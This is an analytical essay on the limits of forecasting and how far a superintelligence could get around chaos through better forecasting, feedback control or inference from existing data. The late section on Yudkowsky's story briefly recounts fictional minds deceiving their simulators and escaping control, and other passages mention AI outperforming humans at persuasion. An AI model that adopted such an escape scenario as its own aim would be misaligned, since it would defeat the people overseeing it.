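### When experts can learn

Some professions forecast much better than others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why. Kahneman was known for studying the mistakes experts make and Klein for studying their skill, but they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning that there are stable links between cues people can identify and what happens next. The expert must also have had enough practice and feedback to learn those links.

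Nurses in intensive care for newborns can spot dangerous infections before blood tests do, because infected babies show early signs that the nurses have learned to recognize from many cases. Share prices offer few reliable signs of how they will move, because a price should already reflect any public information that would help to predict it. Chance can still affect outcomes even when there are reliable signs. A skilled poker player, for example, loses many hands but still makes better bets than a beginner.

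Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". They cite a study published in 2005 by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the long-term forecasts of 284 experts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this failure to the environment the experts were trying to predict. They add that if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

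The conclusion doesn't follow from Tetlock's result, because experts also fail when they lack feedback, as Kahneman and Klein themselves say, and someone who forecasts events ten years away gets very little. Their article describes cases where the judges were at fault. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only some of the judges' information.

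The three eggs are better evidence of permanent uncertainty. A child's sex depends on which sperm reaches the egg, and no forecaster in 1870 could have known that about conceptions years away. This makes it very plausible that some of the most important events of a century can't be predicted a lifetime ahead. But it doesn't show how quickly predictability fades. By 1935 all three men were adults in politics, and a forecaster could study them directly. It also doesn't cover everything about the century, since the eggs probably mattered less to the spread of electricity than to the Second World War.

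### Sotala's reply

Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) that prediction has real limits, but that this doesn't imply that humans are near them or that AI would take long to surpass the human level.

His evidence, set out most fully in a 2016 preprint of the paper, comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. The best of them, the "superforecasters", had no special expertise on most of the questions but beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

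The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to "yes" and "no". A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.5, and one who is certain and wrong scores 2. After the first year the superforecasters averaged 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other volunteers. This exaggerates the gap in skill, because the organisers chose the superforecasters for doing well that year, and some of them had been lucky.

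The superforecasters could also predict events further ahead, though accounts differ on how much further. Sotala's preprint gives the figure best known from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, that they were more accurate 300 days before an event than other volunteers at 100 days. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), citing a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, gives 60 days instead of 100. Both figures may be right, because the newspaper's comparison covers only how well forecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

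Even the smaller of these gaps is hard to explain if chaos was what limited the ordinary volunteers. Tripling the forecast horizon in a chaotic system requires enormously more precise starting data, and the superforecasters mostly read the same news as everyone else. They seem to have reasoned better. One of their techniques was to list what would have to happen for the answer to be yes, then for it to be no, and judge each step separately. An AI could do this for many more possibilities.

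Sotala is right that nothing shows humans are near the limit of prediction, but that isn't evidence that they are far from it. The gap between superforecasters and ordinary volunteers shows only that the ordinary volunteers had room to improve. In the preprint, Sotala made the stronger claim that, in practice, the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do. The tournament can't support that claim, because most of its questions were about events no more than about a year ahead. The abstract of the later version leaves the claim out.

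### AI against human forecasters

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think machines greatly outperform people only in the few tasks, such as chess, where human limitations like slow calculation matter a great deal. In many other tasks, they expect unavoidable error to limit performance, with human performance "essentially near that limit". They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

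AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched the best humans on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions ranged from the price of oil to the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and the scoring rewarded whoever stayed closest to the right answer for longest.

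Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, according to the Hindustan Times. Developers can give their systems fast feedback, which Tetlock's experts lacked. They show the AI only the information available before some past event, score its forecast at once, and repeat this as often as they like. If Tetlock's experts did badly partly because they had too little feedback, fast feedback could remove some of the uncertainty that Kahneman and Klein thought permanent.

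So far, none of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. We would expect AI to match superforecasters if humans were already near the limit and AI had just caught up. The cup is a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, because its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and many of its questions aren't geopolitical. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such wins as "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head tests. A better test would set AI against teams of superforecasters with their usual tools, on several hundred geopolitical questions.

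The prediction looks less safe than it did in 2025, though. The same forecaster points out that some AI systems still can't read certain web pages and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. If they have reached parity despite these fixable faults, they will probably improve further. A "meaningful" lead is also hard to define. Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen. An AI that won only by being better calibrated might not have a meaningful lead.

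AI has also been shown to forecast well on only some kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think it still trails the top superforecasters on these. Conditional questions matter more than ordinary ones for planning, which requires comparing the results of different actions. AI's forecasts over many years remain almost untested because checking them would take decades.

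### What a win says about the ceiling

If an AI beats the best humans by more than luck can explain, the humans were not at the ceiling. The win doesn't show how far away the ceiling is. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has a chance *p* of happening, and a forecaster says *q*. The expected Brier score is

2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*p* − *q*)²

No forecaster can remove the term 2*p*(1 − *p*) from the expected score. If *p* is 80%, this term is 0.32. A human who says 60% can expect a score of 0.40, and an AI that says 70% can expect 0.34. The AI's score is lower, and better forecasting could reduce it by only another 0.02. But if better data could have settled the question completely, nearly all of the 0.34 was removable. Because nobody observes *p*, the two scores are not enough to tell which case applies.

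A tie between two forecasters is no more informative, since they may have tied by making the same mistakes. Astral Codex Ten notes that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year, although some experts attribute this to one large run of bad luck.

A plateau in scores over time would be better evidence of a ceiling. If accuracy on a fixed type of question stopped improving while forecasters kept getting better data and models, the most likely explanation would be that the remaining uncertainty is permanent. AI forecasters have not levelled off in this way so far.

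### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They insist on this condition because in many tests of persuasion, people give up little or nothing by being persuaded. In one evaluation, a language model tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving money away isn't necessarily against a donor's interests, so this doesn't test the prediction, but it does count against the reasoning behind it. If AI can nearly triple the canvassers' results, the canvassers were achieving at most a little over a third of what was possible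 in that setting, far from any limit.

Persuading a population doesn't depend on predicting individuals. If a new appeal raises the share of people who donate from 4% to 12%, it triples the number of gifts, even if nobody could have predicted who would give. Chaos in the brain may protect an individual from precise control, but it does much less to protect a population from a message that works on average.

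## Controlling what cannot be predicted

An agent that can't predict a system may still do well in it. Heninger denies this at the end of his pinball essay, writing that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. His own description of real pinball is evidence against that claim. Skilled players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They can repeat the shot many times because the ball rarely enters the part of the table where its motion is chaotic. Heninger admits this, calling the result "a pretty boring game" in a footnote. He still concludes that chaos limits skill, on the grounds that players often improve by avoiding it.

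One critic who replied to the essay thinks this admission defeats the argument. If a player can keep repeating a safe shot, the score has no obvious limit, however dull the game becomes. The critic also asks what would have changed if the calculation had come out at 120 bounces instead of 12. Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion about skill, so that conclusion can't depend on the number. A player who ignores the rules also has many more ways to get a high score, such as moving the ball with a magnet or gluing false numbers over the display.

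The critic is right about real pinball, because real players see where the ball has gone and act again. But in Heninger's calculation the player can't touch the ball after launching it, so the practical ceiling of about a dozen bounces still holds.

Players also choose which parts of the table to use, and people can make similar choices elsewhere. An investor who can meet all her needs with a safe bond doesn't have to forecast an unpredictable fund. Chaos limits what she can achieve only if she can't get what she wants from the predictable parts of the world.

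### Whether the argument proves too much

Another critic objects that the argument from chaos, in its broadest form, implies that people could not succeed either. Its premises are that chaotic systems are common and that planning requires prediction, and both apply to people as much as to machines. Yet people farm, sail and fly in a chaotic atmosphere, so either a premise is wrong or the conclusion is far too strong.

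A defender could reply that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, so a superintelligence would have only the chaotic remainder to work on. The critic points out that for this to be true, there must be almost nothing left for a superintelligence to find, yet enough for people to make the large scientific advances they expect to make themselves. There must also be no way to avoid or alter a chaotic system.

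This objection defeats the broad argument, but not Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim about particular abilities, since it isn't absurd to say that humans also face a limit on weather forecasting. The critic shows only that nobody has given a good reason to think little predictable structure remains, not that much does.

### Steering by feedback

Feedback control means steering a system by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. For example, when a broom is balanced on an open palm, any slight lean grows quickly, and nobody could say in advance which way the broom would fall if left alone. But someone who watches it and keeps moving their hand beneath it can hold it up for minutes. They only need to predict what the broom will do before their next movement.

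Heninger's critic argues that speed, accurate prediction and strength can partly replace one another. A controller that reacts very quickly can work with crude predictions and weak pushes, because the system it controls never gets far from where it should be. One of the critic's examples is the tokamak, a fusion machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The plasma is highly chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems contain it without being especially intelligent.

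Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that feedback can control a chaotic system with very small adjustments. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many patterns of motion that it would repeat forever if it were exactly on one, but the slightest deviation grows and carries it away. The method is to choose a useful pattern, wait until the system happens to come close to it, and then make a small correction at every step.

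The logistic map, a simple formula that can behave chaotically, shows how this works:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

Here *x* is a number between 0 and 1, and *r* is a setting that the controller can adjust slightly. At *r* = 3.9 the sequence is chaotic. Its simplest hidden pattern is a fixed point, a value that the formula leaves unchanged. Solving *x* = *rx*(1 − *x*) gives *x*\* = 1 − 1/*r*, or about 0.744. Near this point, each step multiplies the deviation by 2 − *r*, or −1.9, so the next value lands on the other side of the fixed point, almost twice as far away. If the sequence starts 0.005 too high and nobody intervenes, it reaches 0.93 after six steps and 0.26 after seven.

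To hold it in place, the controller changes *r* by an amount δ*r*, which moves the next value by *x*\*(1 − *x*\*)δ*r*, or about 0.19δ*r*. If *d* is the present deviation,

next deviation ≈ −1.9*d* + 0.19δ*r*

This is zero when δ*r* is about 10*d*, so a deviation of 0.005 requires raising *r* by about 0.05, or 1.3%. Because the calculation is approximate, a deviation of about 0.0002 remains, and the next correction removes almost all of that. The controller can continue indefinitely without forecasting more than one step ahead.

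The controller may have to wait before it can start. If it can't change *r* by more than 0.05, it can correct only deviations smaller than about 0.005, so it must wait until *x* falls in a window 0.01 wide. If all values between 0 and 1 were equally likely, this would happen about once in 100 steps. If the controller could change *r* by only half as much, it would wait twice as long. Ott and colleagues tested a two-variable system from 128 random starting points and found that the average wait grew roughly as their theory predicted. When they added noise, the system stayed near the fixed point most of the time, but an unusually large disturbance occasionally knocked it away and the controller had to wait again.

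The method doesn't require the system's equations, because a controller can find the hidden patterns, and learn how the system responds near them, from past measurements. Later in 1990, other researchers controlled a physical system this way. They held it in a pattern that repeated every cycle, then in one that repeated every two cycles, and switched between them at will.

Ott and colleagues describe chaos as potentially a great advantage. Small pushes can make a chaotic system follow any of a large number of patterns, whereas they only slightly change the behaviour of a system that repeats stably. The sensitivity that makes long forecasts unreliable also allows a 1.3% adjustment to determine what the system does next.

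### How much a controller has to measure

A controller with poor enough sensors will fail however well it reasons. Suppose it knows only that the system's deviation from its target lies within some interval. Each step multiplies the interval's width by the system's growth factor, *a*, and each bit of measurement halves it. With one bit per step and an *a* of 1.9, the interval becomes 0.95 times as wide at each step, so the uncertainty shrinks. If *a* is 2.1, it becomes 1.05 times as wide, and the controller eventually loses control of the system.

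The data-rate theorem generalizes this. To stabilize a system whose error grows by a factor of *a* each step, a controller needs on average more than log₂ *a* bits of measurement per step. This threshold is 0.93 bits for the logistic map at its fixed point, and at least 2.3 bits per bounce for Heninger's pinball, where the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) worked out how many messages a sensor needs if it must choose from the same fixed list at every step. The shortest list that works has one more message than the whole-number part of the growth factor *a*. When *a* is 1.9, two messages are enough, such as "too high" and "too low". When *a* is 5, the list needs six.

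Such crude sensing keeps the system's deviation from its target bounded, but not small. If random shocks add at most *B* to the deviation at each step, a one-bit controller can hold it within *B*/(1 − *a*/2), which is 20*B* when *a* is 1.9. Three bits per step would hold it within about 1.3*B*. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) draws the same distinction for a wider class of systems, in which noise affects the minimum rate needed for a given standard of performance but not the minimum needed for stability alone.

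Forecasting a system and steering it take about the same total information, but a forecaster needs all of it at the start. Foreseeing 100 bounces of the pinball would take about 232 bits before the launch, which means placing the ball to within roughly 10⁻⁷² metres, an impossible precision. Steering the ball through 100 bounces also takes about 232 bits, but they can arrive two or three at a time. Measuring the ball's path once, to a tenth of a millimetre, is enough to foresee about three bounces. A player who could repeat that measurement and nudge the ball by a millimetre or so between bounces could keep it going indefinitely.

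Mathematicians first proved the theorem for linear systems, in which doubling a deviation doubles its effect. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that the formula also gives the minimum rate for holding a nonlinear system at a fixed point, which supports the figure of 0.93 bits. This result doesn't cover bringing the system to that point from far away. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) notes that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee good control, because a walking machine can remain perfectly predictable after a fault while following the wrong path.

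According to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), the limit also depends on how uncertain the controller is about the system's parameters. A better reasoner that had worked out those parameters more exactly might therefore be able to control the system with poorer sensors.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a paper published in 2000, asked how much each measurement can improve control. They measured uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin that nobody has looked at. Their main result is

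Δ*H*(with feedback) ≤ Δ*H*(without feedback) + *I*

where Δ*H* is the largest reduction in entropy that the controller can achieve, and *I* is the information it gets by measuring the system. Each bit of measurement therefore improves control by at most one bit.

Suppose a controller wants a coin hidden under a cup to show heads, and can only turn the coin over or leave it alone. Without looking, it can't improve the odds. One look supplies one bit of information, which is exactly enough to guarantee heads. But strong or fast machinery can replace measurement as well as prediction. A machine that sets any coin to heads doesn't need to look, because the result is the same whichever side was up. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, though nothing measures its angle.

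Each bit of measurement can improve control by at most one bit, however intelligent the controller. A more intelligent controller may still do better than one that wastes what it measures. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines an optimal controller as one whose gain from feedback equals the information it gathers, and an ordinary controller may fall well short of that. In a complex system, much of the skill is in deciding what to measure and where to act. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies this kind of analysis to turbulent flow along a wall, where the aim is to reduce drag by acting only at the wall, which doesn't require forecasting where each eddy will go.

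### When short forecasts are enough

The economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster during the Second World War. Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. Statisticians found that these forecasts were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop. Arrow recalled that they were told the Commanding General knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

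Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, examine whether planners need to see so far ahead. The decision-maker in their model can only adapt to her environment, not influence it as a controller can. She might run a firm that adjusts its output as prices change. Each period has a best level of output, which she knows only through forecasts, and her loss grows with the square of the gap between her output and that level. Changing output also costs ½α times the square of the change, so α measures how expensive it is to adjust. One change of four units costs 8α, while four changes of one unit cost 2α in total. Early warning is therefore valuable because it lets her change output gradually.

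The best policy is to set output at a weighted average of its old level and the levels she expects to be best now and in later periods. Millner and Heyen regard an α of 3 as fairly large. With that α, if she discounts the future by 5% per period, their formula puts 58% of the weight on the old level, 19% on the present period, 11% on the next, and about 0.1% on all periods ten or more ahead combined.

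The value of a long-range forecast depends on what other forecasts a decision maker has. If all of them are so weak that they barely change her beliefs, the long-range ones can be more useful than the short-range ones, because the distant future is more uncertain, so there is more to learn about it, and she has longer to act on a warning. But this calculation leaves out the new forecasts she gets every period. If she misjudges prices ten periods ahead, she will have nine more chances to correct the mistake before it matters.

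To allow for this, the 2018 working version of the paper gives her a fixed amount of forecast accuracy to divide among different time horizons. She puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when adjusting is extremely expensive. The working version concludes that short-range predictability is "often" more valuable, while the abstract of the published version says only that it can be.

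"Short" here means a small number of forecast updates, which might be four days for weather or a year for quarterly economic forecasts. Millner and Heyen also assume that overshooting is as bad as undershooting, and that the decision-maker can always change course at some loss. They accept that a forecast has to reach as far as the outcome when the decision can't be revised along the way, as when a farmer chooses what to plant and can't change it before the harvest. The model also doesn't cover an agent powerful enough to change what it is trying to predict.

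### What control depends on

An agent can replace a long forecast with control only if it can act often enough and soon enough, and it still needs a shorter forecast. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) dealt with systems that change as fast as the controller can respond, or faster. Each correction was calculated one or more cycles before the system needed it, so the controller had to predict over its own delay. In the logistic map, an error of 0.0005 in measuring *x* takes between three and four steps to grow to 0.005, the largest deviation that a 1.3% adjustment can correct. A controller that takes longer than that to respond can't bring the system back with an adjustment of that size.

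The controller must also be able to push hard enough. The method of Ott and colleagues works with tiny pushes partly because a chaotic system eventually wanders back to where the controller wants it. But many failures can't be reversed, such as a pinball dropping between the flippers or a patient dying from a wrong dose. If a step can't be undone, the agent has to get it right in advance, which again depends on prediction.

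Access matters as much as strength in controlling a system. A superintelligence might know exactly which change in interest rates would steady a country's economy, but it can't make the change unless it controls the central bank or can persuade the people who do. It also has to learn how a system responds to interventions, either from existing records or by trying some.

An agent with all of this may not need much intelligence. People already build fast, simple controllers for many unstable machines, and a superintelligence could do little better where those controllers work well. It could improve more on systems where the hard part is finding where a small push would have a large effect.

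### Steering the weather

One critic of the chaos argument quotes a line credited to the mathematician John von Neumann: "What we cannot predict, we shall control." The atmosphere is a hard test of this claim. If small disturbances can start a storm, others can in principle prevent one, but people have had little success so far. In Project Stormfury, American aircraft seeded hurricanes with silver iodide in an attempt to weaken them. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, note that cloud seeding works only in air that already holds more water vapour than it normally can, and that its implications for severe weather are unclear.

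Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried to use a system's chaos to control it. They worked with Lorenz's 1963 model, which has three variables and circles around one of two "wings" before switching unpredictably to the other. One run of the model stood in for nature, and the controller had only imperfect observations of it to forecast from, as real forecasters do. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), the controller ran three forecasts and, if any of them showed a switch to the other wing, added tiny pushes to prevent it. This kept the system on the chosen wing at least 80% of the time. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (2023), Sun, Miyoshi and Richard used similar pushes to avoid extreme events in a larger toy model that the controller could only partly observe.

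These results show that control can work when forecasts are short and observations poor. But the experimenters could change any variable they liked. Miyoshi and Sun, quoted by IFLScience, say real-world application depends on the right pushes being "within our engineering capability". *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) calls finding a practical way to make such pushes a major challenge in its own right. Its proposed method for choosing them is valid only over short periods in which chaos doesn't dominate, so it loses much of the amplification that chaos was supposed to provide.

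More realistic simulations have been less encouraging. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) reports that experiments assuming a perfect model couldn't reliably find small pushes that exploit chaos. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) found that interventions high in the atmosphere had limited effects. It also found that in a simulation based on actual conditions in July 2007, large interventions sometimes produced physically inconsistent results and made the simulation fail.

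Some researchers now search for interventions using AI weather models, which need little computing power. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) takes this approach, and mentions a Japanese research programme that aims to find ways to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050. But an AI model that fails to reproduce the butterfly effect could show no effect from a small disturbance that would change the weather in the real atmosphere. Any intervention that looks promising in an AI model therefore needs to be tested in a physics-based model, and eventually outdoors.

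The main obstacles to controlling a storm would probably be placing instruments throughout it and finding something that could push it in the right places, rather than handling the information. For a system that is unstable in many directions at once, the data-rate formula adds up the bits needed for each direction. If a storm had 1,000 independent ways to deviate, and each deviation doubled daily, a controller would need just over 1,000 bits a day, about as much as a short text message. This is only a rough guide for something as nonlinear as a storm, and controlling small eddies would take far more data, but sending and processing that data would still be much easier than the physical work.

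An agent could prevent some hurricane damage without steering hurricanes. Heninger's critic suggests changing taxes and insurance decades in advance, so that fewer people build houses on exposed coasts. This requires influence over governments and insurers and the knowledge that storms will keep hitting those coasts, but no forecast of any particular storm. A superintelligence with that influence, or with a fleet of aircraft and a dense network of sensors, could get around much of the limit that chaos places on forecasting, but it could not do so by thinking alone.

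## What can be learned from data already collected

A mind that can only think is limited to what others have already recorded, whereas a controller takes new measurements as it goes. How much such a mind can discover therefore depends on how much people have missed in those records.

### The alien message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people miss nearly everything they could learn from the data they have. Most of the piece is a short story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night some of the stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Read as ones and zeros, the changes form a message of about 4.2 million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. The message nearly repeats itself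 every 32 bits and every 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid of cells.

After years of work, two theories remain. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a pattern in which each cell changes by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. Ten years after the first grid, the first 128 bits of a second one fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automaton theories. By the fifth grid, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will receive. The grids are frames of video from slow and rather dim aliens, whose computers apparently run the human universe as a simulation. The humans eventually trick the aliens and break out with the help of made-to-order proteins, much as in the story that Kelly attacked. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

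Yudkowsky argues that nobody, including Einstein, has come close to using data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still consider Newton's theory more likely, but general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

The events of the story support pure thought less than its moral does. A planet of brilliant people spent ten years without settling which of the two theories was right, then settled it with about two minutes of new data.

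### How far thirty bits go

Forming a hypothesis doesn't require data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, decades before Einstein used it, and a program that printed every possible equation in order of length would eventually print Einstein's. But confirming a hypothesis requires an observation that it predicted better than its rivals did.

A few observations can be enough to single out one hypothesis among many. Thirty yes-or-no answers can pick one out of a billion equally likely hypotheses, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. An uncompressed frame from a basic webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, has over seven million bits. By this count, a single frame could in principle distinguish more than 2^7,000,000 hypotheses, which is why Yudkowsky thinks people vastly underestimate what data can reveal.

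But the thirty answers have to be well chosen. Suppose that hypotheses with a combined probability *p* predict "yes" and the rest predict "no". A "yes" has probability *p* and eliminates 1 − *p* of the total, while a "no" has probability 1 − *p* and eliminates *p*. The share that a reasoner can expect to eliminate is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

A reasoner can expect a yes-or-no observation to eliminate at most half of the probability spread across the hypotheses, and this maximum is reached when half of the probability lies with hypotheses that predict "yes". Yudkowsky accepts one half as the theoretical limit for one bit. If 99% of the probability lies with hypotheses that predict "yes", the reasoner can expect to eliminate only about 2%, because a "no" would be very informative but is rare.

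Most of the bits in a video carry little information. Yudkowsky notes that a repetitive message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In a long 2023 reply to the story, the physicist and blogger titotal asks what the 21st frame of a falling apple could add to the first 20. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains billions of bits but almost no information about the room.

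### Data that cannot decide

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows what happens when two hypotheses predict the same data. For hypotheses *A* and *B* and data *D*,

*P*(*A* | *D*) / *P*(*B* | *D*) = [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)] × [*P*(*D* | *A*) / *P*(*D* | *B*)]

The left-hand side is the odds between the hypotheses after seeing the data. The first term on the right is the odds beforehand, which reflect only the prior plausibility of each hypothesis. If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the second term is 1 and the odds don't change. Thinking longer can correct a mistake in working out what a hypothesis predicts, but if the correct predictions are equal, only prior plausibility can favour one hypothesis over the other.

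Questions about cause and effect often have this form. Suppose doctors measure the level of a protein, *X*, and the severity of a disease, *Y*, in a large number of patients. They put both on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and their correlation is 0.8. Perhaps the protein causes the disease:

*Y* = 0.8*X* + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36

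Or perhaps the disease raises the protein:

*X* = 0.8*Y* + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36

In the first case the variance of *Y* is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with *X* is 0.8. The second case gives the same numbers with *X* and *Y* swapped. Averages, variances and the covariance fully describe a pair of jointly normal variables, so the two hypotheses give any set of patient records the same probability, and adding more patients doesn't help to choose between them.

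An intervention can easily distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the doctors use a drug to set the protein level to 2 in 25 patients. If the protein causes the disease, average severity should be near 1.6. If the disease raises the protein, changing the protein won't affect the disease, and average severity should stay near 0. Chance would typically move the average by 0.2 or less, much less than the difference between the two predictions.

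A third possibility is that some unmeasured gene raises both the protein level and the severity of the disease. This also fits the records perfectly and, like the second hypothesis, predicts an average near 0 when the doctors set the protein level. To tell the two apart, the doctors would have to change the severity of the disease and see whether the protein level changed too. A clever reasoner would see that it needed both experiments, but it couldn't infer their results from the records.

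The perfect tie depends on the bell curves. Suppose instead that *X* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and *Y* is *X* plus independent noise that is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The spread of *Y* is then the same for every *X*. But the spread of *X* changes with *Y*, because *X* must be near 0 when *Y* is near 0 and near 1 when *Y* is near 2, while a *Y* of 1 is compatible with every *X*. This is hard to explain if *Y* is the cause and the noise is independent of it. A reasoner willing to assume independent noise can therefore work out which variable is the cause from observations alone, though the correlation by itself would not be enough.

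Existing records also contain the results of interventions that other people made. If a hospital once gave the drug to a random half of its patients for some other reason and measured severity afterwards, its files may contain the answer. So a mind limited to old data can sometimes learn from interventions as well as from passive observation, but it can't choose which interventions were made.

### Two apples and a spaceship

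The reply by titotal applies these limits to the falling apple. Yudkowsky's claim, as titotal reads it, is that three frames would make Newton's theory of gravity highly probable, and that a picture of an apple and a picture of grass would give general relativity a decent probability. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but titotal argues that merely inventing the equations would be trivial, and that what matters is whether the frames give a reasoner usable knowledge.

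Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side drop at the same rate and don't visibly move towards each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Even in a perfect vacuum, each apple would move only about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the point.) When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s, he needed lead balls weighing about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

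The frames would also fit many other explanations for the fall. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Objects might have a hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them down. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. If masses attract each other, there must be an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, and it is still unclear how the attraction changes with distance. Some readers answered that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly weakens in inverse proportion to the area of the sphere it covers. titotal accepted that the law would be worth considering, but replied that nothing in three frames shows that the force varies with distance.

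The spaceship case is close to the thought that led Einstein to general relativity, which was that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. A superintelligence might well notice the same thing in the video and follow it to a theory of curved space and time, so Yudkowsky's literal claim is plausible. But the theory would be suggested by two explanations looking identical, and the frames can't show which one is right. Over a fall of one metre, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly a nanometre, about a million times less than a webcam pixel is likely to cover.

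Most of the replies to titotal were about the remaining consideration, prior plausibility. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program for producing the data and halves its starting probability for every extra bit of length. A hypothesis 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less likely. If general relativity were the shorter theory, the reasoner could favor it over Newton's without any evidence that distinguishes them.

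One commenter suggested that people may find Newton's theory of gravity simpler than Einstein's only because flat space feels natural to them, since Einstein's equations fit on one line for someone who knows the mathematics of curved spaces. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and much less computing, and that a programmer simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, just a constant downward pull. The commenter replied that titotal was confusing a law that is easy to compute with one that is short to state. For example, the theory of the force that binds atomic nuclei is short to state but extremely hard to compute.

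This is a good reply, but it isn't enough to defend the claim about the apple video. In the discussion, titotal conceded that general relativity can count as the simpler theory for someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. Physicists learned those facts from experiments, and the frames don't contain them. Another commenter pointed out that a program to reproduce the video must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more bits than any law of physics. A reasoner might accept a slightly longer law if it made the description of everything else much shorter, so comparing the laws alone doesn't settle which hypothesis the reasoner would favor.

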